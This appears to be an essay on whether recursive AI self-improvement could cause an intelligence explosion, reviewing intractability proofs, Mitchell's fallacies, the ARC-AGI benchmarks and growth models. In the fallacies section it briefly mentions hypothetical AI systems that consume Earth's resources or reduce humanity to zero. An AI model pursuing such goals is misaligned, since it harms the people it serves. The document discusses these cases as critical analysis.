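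They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each item of data pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of up to *n* zeros and ones, with something a person might do in it. The pairs come from a distribution 𝒟, which fixes how often each pair turns up. For each situation, *B*ₛ is the set of human-like behaviours, out of a set *B* of all possible ones. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

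Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking behaviours at random, and ε(*n*) is a small margin above chance. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. If there are two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, and the margin is 1/*n*, then a program facing situations of length 100 has to be right only 51 per cent of the time. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

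Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning and connect it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone receives pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string and *y* is 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short, fast program predicts *y* from *x* every time or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so nearly all computer scientists believe it has no fast solution.

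The proof is by contradiction. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We could give it the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the behaviour, then run it several times, test the resulting programs on fresh pairs, and keep the best. If a perfect program exists, the method should find one that beats chance. Otherwise, no program it finds can beat chance. The test would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, but that problem has no fast solution, so the method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong about human behaviour in a vast number of situations however impressive it looks.

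The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's method had to work on data about human behaviour, but the proof gives it the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, which needn't resemble anything a person does. A method could succeed on the human data and fail on those pairs, just as someone who can finish most English sentences may be unable to guess a stranger's password. The proof works only if the method must succeed on every distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore proved only that no fast method can learn everything, and computer scientists have known results of that sort since the 1980s.

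Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. A chess player's moves obey the rules of chess, for example, and photographs of the world have a regular structure. The unrestricted distributions include some in which a cryptographic function scrambles each situation to produce the "behaviour". A computer can easily generate examples, but nobody expects a learner to find the pattern, and van Rooij and colleagues don't show that people behave like this.

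Guerzhoy checks his diagnosis by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can learn to label those photographs, although machines have done so since 2012. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell light pictures from dark ones.

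The mistake resembles Chollet's use of the no-free-lunch theorem, except that van Rooij and colleagues rely on the worst case instead of the average. They anticipate this objection by pointing out that they made Dr. Ingenia's task easier than any real engineer's, giving her perfect data and setting a very low standard. But they also made it harder by letting the data be anything at all, so the real task may be easier than hers.

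Guerzhoy doubts that anyone can easily repair the proof, because a repair would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and would have to account for the built-in assumptions of learning methods. A method whose assumptions suit the data can succeed where a blind search would fail. Finding some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable would not necessarily show a weakness of machines. If a person encrypts a message with a secret random key, for instance, no machine can learn to predict the result without seeing the key, but no human observer could predict it either.

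He says he hasn't proved the opposite. Learning human behaviour from data could still be intractable, and van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. Chalmers never claimed it was, since he allowed that defeaters could prevent it.

Even if the proof were repaired, it would not address the ability needed for an intelligence explosion. In AI-by-Learning, a program's behaviour counts as correct only if it is something a human would do. A brilliant Go move that no human would ever play would count as wrong because it isn't in *B*ₛ, and so would a way of designing a better AI that no human would have thought of.

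## Whether success at tests leads to general intelligence

No one has proved that machines can't match people, but we can't infer from this how close they are. AI systems keep passing tests that once seemed to require real intelligence, and each time somebody calls the result a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, blames this optimism on four fallacies, which she thinks help explain why the field has swung between excitement and disappointment since the 1950s.

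### Mitchell's four fallacies

Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that success at a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence. Deep Blue was praised as the start of an AI revolution, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence". Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared the assumption to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought the obstacle to such progress was always common sense.

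People also assume that whatever is easy for them will be easy for a machine. Walking down a crowded street without bumping into anyone takes us no thought, but it has proved much harder to automate than chess. Hans Moravec explained this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, by arguing that perception and movement rest on a billion years of evolution, while deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top. Reasoning feels like more work to us than seeing, though seeing takes far more. Mitchell illustrates the mistake with AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 remark that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. When DeepMind called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", Marcus answered that charades is much harder for a machine, because it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

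Mitchell's third criticism is of the words researchers use to describe their programs. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", his term for naming parts of a program after human abilities. A researcher who names her main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what she needs to show. McDermott advised calling it G0034 instead, to see whether she could still convince anyone that it understood. Mitchell finds the same habit in IBM's claim that its quiz-playing system Watson could "read" medical texts, and in the names of benchmarks. A program that beats people on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset may be poor at answering questions in general, because it may have learned a statistical shortcut that doesn't work outside that test.

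The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell goes further than Chollet did in 2017 by including emotion as well as the body. She argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports a "pure rationality" separate from emotions and cultural biases. She raises this objection to Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence, which uses up the Earth's resources making paperclips, and to Russell's climate-control system, which decides to reduce the human population to zero. She says both machines combine superhuman ability with a complete lack of common sense.

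### Objections to the paper

An online critic answered her fallacy by fallacy in *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*. The reviewer accepts that people overrate first steps but argues that narrow methods do spread to new tasks. DeepMind, for example, moved quickly from AlphaGo to MuZero, which also learned to play Atari games. The reviewer also thinks GPT-3 differed in kind from a chess program, guessing that it had 1 per cent of general intelligence against 0.001 per cent for the chess program. Those percentages are made up, as the reviewer more or less admits, and no scale exists to measure them. But the underlying point is good, because GPT-3 could attempt many tasks it wasn't built for.

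The reviewer thinks AI researchers already know about Moravec's paradox. The paradox also supports the sceptics' case less than it seems to. If abstract reasoning is easier for machines than walking, they may become good at mathematics and AI research long before they can clear a table.

On the fourth fallacy, the reviewer says that even if the body does some of our thinking, a machine would at most need more computing power, perhaps 100 times as much. A commenter gives a better reason to think bodies matter. A baby can push a block and compare the result with what happens when she leaves it alone, which shows her the effect of pushing more clearly than any amount of video could.

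On emotion, the reviewer says Mitchell commits the third fallacy on her own list, because she expects machine intelligence to resemble ours. A chess program that protected its pawns at all costs, instead of its king, would pursue a silly goal skilfully. This is a good reply about goals, but it doesn't answer part of Mitchell's objection. A machine that wanted to defeat people would have to predict them, and that takes common sense. Even so, a machine could know what people want without wanting it too. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop where Mitchell presented the fallacies, warns against dismissing such features as quirks of human design. It argues that any general intelligence might need some of them, which may be true but has not been shown.

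Some of Mitchell's examples have held up better than others. As she thought, Deep Blue and Watson did not lead to anything general. Self-driving cars still support her, at least by LeCun's demanding standard of a car that can drive itself in all conditions. But she also listed holding a conversation as hard for machines, and language models now do it routinely. Unlike the monkey's climb, which contributed nothing to the moon landing, GPT-3 has turned out to be a real step, because developers build today's reasoning models on language models of the same general kind.

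### Skill that data can buy

Mitchell doesn't explain in her paper how to distinguish a real step toward general intelligence from a false one. Two years earlier, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) had proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

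Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. They are equally skilful, but by Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent if neither had a head start. If the first had already practised a nearly identical game for years, its quick progress would be weak evidence of intelligence. The definition therefore accounts for what a system knew beforehand, how much experience it had with the task, and how different the task was from anything it had met before. It also accounts for the range of tasks the system can learn.

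This gives Chollet an answer to the writer Pamela McCorduck's old complaint that whenever somebody gets a computer to do something clever, critics reply, "that's not thinking". Chollet says people are right to judge a computer differently from a person with the same skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it. A chess program's skill may show only how clever its programmers were. He concludes that skill at a task can't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

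*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. If it were, a wise old judge who learns slowly would be less intelligent than a quick student.

Developers may be able to use data in the same way to give AI systems some skill at AI research. But research keeps producing new problems, so the data needed for the rest of that skill may not exist. In that case, intelligence in Chollet's sense would matter a great deal.

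### Three sets of puzzles

Chollet designed a test to go with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. A task in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 squares on a side. The second grid in each pair is the first one changed according to a rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which takes people about 30 seconds.

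ARC's tasks draw only on "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object and some basic geometry. Mitchell similarly writes that common sense will require infants' core knowledge of space, objects and other agents, and the ability to form abstractions and analogies, and that "no one yet knows how to capture" these in machines. ARC is therefore a fair test of part of her claim as well as his.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder. A solver may have to apply several rules in order or work out what a symbol stands for. People need about five minutes per task.

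The third version, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is a set of small video games without instructions. Chollet co-founded the foundation, a non-profit that now runs the tests. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. The player learns from the prompt that this is a game and that the goal is to win, but has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

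The score depends on how many actions a system takes. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the system needs *a*, the system scores

(*h*/*a*)²,

with a cap just above the human standard. Taking twice as many actions as a person earns 25 per cent, and taking ten times as many would earn 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last is worth five times as much as the first.

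The foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only those that at least two of them had completed. The figure therefore means that each game can be solved by some ordinary people, but a typical person would probably fail at many of them.

### The scores as a test of the distinction

For its first five years, results on ARC-AGI-1 supported Chollet's view. The winner of a 2020 competition scored 20 per cent with a brute-force search through possible programs. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that by early 2024 developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, yet the best score was only about 34 per cent. If size and data were enough to produce general ability, the score should have risen much further.

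Two changes then raised the scores. Some competitors began adjusting a model's weights during the test, a method called test-time training, which reached 53.5 per cent in 2024. OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoned at length before answering. Models now score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-1.

Pure language models scored 0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 when ARC Prize (2025) launched it, and o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025. The best entry in that year's competition, which limited computing power, scored 24 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI reported in its own results table that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0 per cent.

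The foundation suspects that part of this 16-month rise came from training on similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended this. A computer can check answers to these puzzles, so a model can generate millions of practice puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. As evidence, the foundation cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's number codes for colours although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. This shows that ARC puzzles were in the model's training data, but not how much of its score came from that.

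The third version makes it harder to gain skill through training. The foundation published only 25 games and kept back 110 others, which it deliberately made harder and different in kind. When it released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. That was very poor even allowing for the severe scoring, since finishing just the first level of every game at human speed would have earned nearly 7 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions, and 99.9 per cent under conditions that OpenAI had designed to help its models remember.

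The foundation had expected that machines would still need many more actions than people even when they could finish the games. In its run at the highest reasoning setting under OpenAI's conditions, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. This sceptical prediction failed, and the sceptics reported the failure themselves. In June, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) had described systems as "near the floor" on the kind of reasoning ARC isolates, a description that Astra's result made out of date.

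Astra learned each game from less play than people needed, but by Chollet's definition the number of actions is only part of the calculation. That number leaves out the thinking between actions and everything the model learned in training, which was vastly more text than any person reads. It also leaves out money. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human players roughly $13 a game.

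How much the result should change anyone's mind depends on how likely a system without general ability was to score as well. Suppose a general learner had a 90 per cent chance of scoring this well and a system with only narrow skills had a 30 per cent chance. The score would then triple the odds that Astra is a general learner. But if OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar games, the narrow system's chance might be 80 per cent, and the score would barely change the odds. Outsiders can't easily check which of these figures is closer to the truth.

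*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also raises the possibility that ARC as a whole may measure a talent for one class of puzzle. Other tests give mixed evidence on whether Astra's leap on ARC was general. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at long pieces of knowledge work but worse at customer support for banks and at scientific Python. If ARC measured an ability underlying all the others, the leap should have shown up more widely. But Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index with a harder one the next day, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that OpenAI reported 98 per cent for Astra on a set of expert-level mathematics problems.

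### What a harness adds

A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools the model can use and what it can still see from earlier in the task. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. Between turns, ARC Prize's own Standard harness preserves only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

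| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the other. On these games, Astra seems to have benefited more from keeping track of what it had already worked out than from thinking longer about each move.

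Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, eight times Sol's 7.8 per cent. Many reports instead compare Sol's score with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which came from a different harness. TNW made this mistake itself before explaining it.

Comparing the models with people is more complicated, because a player in the foundation's testing centre remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, whereas a model in the Standard harness loses all its reasoning after every move except what it wrote in its notes. OpenAI had complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level, but Sol finished all six once it could keep its reasoning. The complaint is reasonable, and the Provider Adapter is closer to a person's situation. But memory can't fully explain Astra's result, because tripling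 Sol's score of 7.8 per cent would bring it to only about 23 per cent.

ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness. It is also wary of harnesses because some contain human insight about the games. Researchers at Duke University built one after seeing a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, only manages memory and gives no advice about the games, according to ARC Prize. Live Science says rival developers can't use it, while TNW says it relies on documented features that any developer can call. Both could be right if outsiders can use the features with OpenAI's models but not with other companies'.

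Whether the 99.9 per cent should be credited to the model alone matters for marketing but has little bearing on self-improvement, because a company that wanted AI to do its research would use the best harness it had.

### Learning that lasts

According to The Week, Bostrom told Business Insider that AI shows the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but lacks continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. He therefore compared it to a brilliant recruit for whom every day is the first day on the job.

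A perfect score on ARC wouldn't answer him. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether models can reuse the rules they infer, notes that "skill acquisition" in ARC means working out a rule within one task, not learning over a longer period. The games test how a model handles a game it hasn't seen before, so it gets no credit for being better at the fiftieth game than at the first.

Astra learned a good deal within a game. In a maze game with guards, it used a third harness that let it write and run code. It started with a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and another for dealing with moving patrols. A developer could save those programs for the next game, but a skill that nobody can put into words, such as changing gear by feel, would be lost.

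For a model to keep such skills, developers would have to change its weights. Test-time training shows that this is possible on a small scale, and NVIDIA's team won the 2025 competition with a fairly small model that used it. Continuously updating a large model that millions of people share is harder. New training can damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

Lasting learning can still happen when developers train the next model. Waiting for that would do little harm to a project of a few days, but much more to a research programme of several years, in which people gradually develop a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing.

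ARC Prize names another gap between its games and general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a player can always tell when a level is over, but research often has no such signal. In an April paper, the foundation said that models reason well only in fields where they already have the knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly. It thought machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach. Astra's results weaken the claim that models need prior knowledge, because the games avoid language and cultural knowledge, but not the claim that they need exact checks, since finishing a level is an exact check.

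### Who moved the goalposts

Chollet did name his test in advance. He published ARC in 2019, before he could know how language models would develop. Before any system had come close to beating ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's paper also defined beating it as matching human efficiency on unseen games, averaged over the private ones. Astra met that standard on half of the private games, with the help of the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize called the result "a material milestone" but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

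That position is consistent if passing is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, and ARC Prize had warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It can still look like moving the goalposts, especially as ARC Prize describes its series as the only benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence. However, ARC Prize has also relaxed one rule in the machines' favour. The April paper said that the official leaderboard would not use a harness, but ARC Prize now reports results both with and without one.

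Marcus also risked being proved wrong when he chose ten feats for his bet. Mitchell risked less, because her paper gives no score or date that would show she was wrong, and she ends it by asking how anyone could measure progress towards human-level AI.

The companies also choose the test conditions, sometimes after seeing the results. TNW reports that OpenAI gave Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6 per cent in a draft announcement and 99.99 per cent in the published version, and that five other figures changed after publication. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points from run to run. Two Stanford researchers called the practice "benchmaxxing", which means repeating a test under different conditions until the score improves.

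The foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. If nobody could find any more, it would be hard to deny that machines had general intelligence, at least for tasks done on a screen. Such tasks seem to be getting harder to find. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about 18 months, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months, or a little longer if only results with the Standard harness count. ARC Prize will announce the results of this year's open competition on 4 December 2026. It is also considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, for which it has no benchmark yet.

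## Whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down

A machine with general intelligence could help to build its successor without setting off an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's third premise requires each generation to improve on the last by enough, and quickly enough, for progress to keep accelerating. Thorstad (2024) disputes this requirement in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to ours, but he still thinks it "should be uncontroversial" that the growth claim is false.

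### The growth claim

He attacks the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until the machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Exponential growth, in which a quantity rises by the same percentage every year, is often too slow for this. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years even if the quantity doubles every two years.

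Most believers therefore have hyperbolic growth in mind, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad cites world population as a case in which such a curve misled people. Population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which it became infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion. A curve that fits the past is thus weak evidence that rapid growth will last. But population still rose from 1.6 billion to 4 billion between 1900 and 1975, so growth can bring large changes before it levels off.

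### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Thorstad begins by arguing that a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, and that showing such growth is physically possible isn't enough. That standard is fair for Bostrom's 18-month figure, but someone who predicts only that AI progress will speed up for a few years is claiming much less and needs less evidence.

Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the shallow, easily fooled fish are caught first and the ones left are deeper and warier. In the United States, every billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry's research effort grew 18-fold. Thorstad argues that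 machines would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking. He concedes that machines would master a large body of knowledge more easily than people do.

He is probably right that ideas run out, but progress need not slow as a result. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can accelerate even as each improvement takes more work, as long as effort grows faster than the difficulty. AI research may be an example. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 post on Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated although each unit has cost more than the last. They still conclude that an explosion is less likely, because ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Chollet's claim that science advances steadily despite growing effort also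 leaves open what happens when each advance adds to the number of researchers.

Physical limits and cost are further obstacles. Packing more transistors onto a chip makes it run hotter, the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits must stop hardware growth at some point. They restrict software less, because better software can get more out of existing chips.

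Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

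That evidence depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players are rated in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its progress is a straight line on the Elo scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks believers in a singularity who say that intelligence has grown a millionfold to explain what they mean.

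A blog post from Princeton University's technology policy centre, CITP, uses chess to question Good's word "unquestionably". If a machine's speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, making it ten times as intelligent adds only a fixed amount to that speed, and its intelligence rises in nearly a straight line. The post's author finds such returns very plausible for machine design, but says that nobody can know for sure. The example is still enough to challenge "unquestionably", because it shows that a feedback loop needn't produce an explosion.

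### What Chalmers and Bostrom offer in reply

Thorstad also thinks Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person is too little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He adds that Chalmers switches between intelligence and the ability to design things. Some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer, and Turing's machines couldn't design anything. The example therefore doesn't show one generation passing a gain in design ability to the next, which an intelligence explosion requires.

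Bostrom's defence is more detailed. He writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of intelligence takes. Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers who had copied a human brain into a computer could quickly simplify the copy. An AI trained on a small database could later absorb the Library of Congress, or run on better hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would add up to superintelligence. He observes that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has gained only limited abilities from it. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight into software might be enough, but Thorstad replies that this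 restates the hope it is supposed to support.

Bostrom needs recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises to get hyperbolic growth. He supposes that systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which is about the historical rate for chips and software advances combined. Thorstad answers that the effort wasn't constant, since it rose 18-fold for chips, and that doubling the hardware doesn't double the intelligence.

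### A simple model

How much the 18-fold rise matters depends on how strongly extra researchers offset the growing difficulty. Economists have a standard formula for this, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, explains how to apply it to AI. (Forethought is a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI.) Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* gets twice as much AI work out of the same computers, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then

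rate of change of *A* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

The constant *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *λ* measures how much adding researchers speeds up research, and it is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If *λ* is 0.9, doubling the number of researchers makes research 1.87 times as fast. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of *A* cuts its percentage growth rate by about 24 per cent.

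With a fixed number of human researchers, growth always slows, as Thorstad expects. But suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. The amount of labour then rises in proportion to *A*, and substituting *A* for *L* gives

rate of change of *A* ∝ *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*).

Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Growth therefore accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if *λ* is smaller.

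If *λ* is 0.9 and *β* is 0.4, *λ* − *β* is 0.5. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes about 2.8 months. If *λ* − *β* is −0.5 instead, each doubling takes about 41 per cent longer than the one before, and the second takes about 5.7 months.

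| *λ* − *β* | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 | 13.2 months |
| 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 40 months |
| −0.5 | 4, 5.7, 8, 11.3 | About 25 years |

The difference between 13 months and 25 years comes entirely from two exponents that nobody has measured well. Even in the slowest case, *A* quadruples in under ten months, so self-improvement that is slowing down could still cause trouble for anyone who has to respond to it.

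The formula also shows how far Thorstad's example of chips supports him. Capacity that doubles every two years from 1971 to 2014 grows about 3-million-fold. If an 18-fold rise in effort was enough to sustain that growth, *β* is only about a fifth of *λ*. Ideas did get harder to find, but slowly compared with the gains. If chips had supplied their own researchers, in numbers that rose with capacity, and nothing else had been scarce, progress would have accelerated. Bostrom's argument therefore still holds after the correction about effort. The correction about intelligence weakens it more, although twice the hardware can at least run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, however intelligent each one is. Chip-making also needs factories and money, which the formula leaves out.

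In this model, the amount of AI labour explodes. Ord stresses that a thousandfold increase in efficiency is not a thousandfold increase in intelligence. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Why nothing becomes infinite

In the accelerating case, the doubling times sum to 4/(1 − 0.707), or about 13.7 months. Mathematically, *A* doubles infinitely many times within that time. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would really happen.

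The formula reaches infinity because it sets no minimum time for a doubling. The tenth would take about five days and the twentieth about four hours. But people or AI systems would still have to run the experiments, train the next model and put it to work. Ord calls the time each round of this loop takes the generation time, and shows that *A* can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If every doubling needed a new training run, and no run could take less than a week, the acceleration would end after about nine doublings. *A* would by then be about 500 times its original level, and would then double weekly until it met some other limit.

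Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. It occurs if the rate of change is proportional to *A* log *A*, for example because each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the total number rises. Growth could therefore be explosive even if it can't become infinite. A formula can also describe a real process well over a large range and fail near the end, as the exponential formula does for bacteria growing in a dish.

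### The slowest step

Thorstad's remaining objection is that one stubborn step can hold back the whole process. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and AI makes eight weeks of it instant. The other two weeks remain, so the project goes at most five times faster, however good the AI becomes at its part. If the eight weeks merely go ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 weeks and the gain is about 3.6-fold. Thorstad's own example has nine-tenths of the work speeding up, which allows at most a tenfold gain.

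Waiting for experiments seems the most likely bottleneck in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its 2024 research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, argues in a separate report (listed in the references of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, 2026) that limits on how much work can be done in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI does all the research.

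Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts for a similar reason. AI may improve one component of the training process much faster than another, and overall progress will then stall until AI can improve the slower one too. Some components also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, is the main reply. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the slow part of research, the last two weeks of the ten-week project, may also keep getting faster. Eth and Davidson conclude that software improvements alone could plausibly make progress accelerate, even if the stock of hardware stopped growing on the day AI took over the research.

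Work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues casts some doubt on this. They found that better algorithms have brought larger gains for big training runs than for small ones, which suggests that many improvements help only as computing power grows. In the extreme case, new algorithms would achieve nothing until companies bought more chips. Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation, which is that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the hardware were fixed, they might look for different ones. Past data can't settle this because the industry has never had to stop buying chips.

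### How strong the loop is now

Ord's simple model has AI doing all the research, which it doesn't yet. Cunningham, who works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, set out with eight other economists to find out whether the present loop is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". By this they mean that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. Their test multiplies three quantities, and the loop passes if the result is greater than 1:

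- The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which in the simple model equals *λ*/*β*. Both efficiency and effort roughly triple each year, so they set it at 1.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. When developers need 2.72 times less computing power to train a model of a given ability, the best models gain about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
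- The response of research to capability is how much one more ECI point adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence about it.

One divided by 6.5 is 0.15, so each extra ECI point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since said in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach 15 per cent a point.

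At a rate of 9 per cent per point, making the software 10 per cent more efficient adds about 6 per cent to research effort. In Ord's fully automated case, which measures how efficiently AI runs rather than how efficiently it is trained, a 10 per cent improvement would add 10 per cent.

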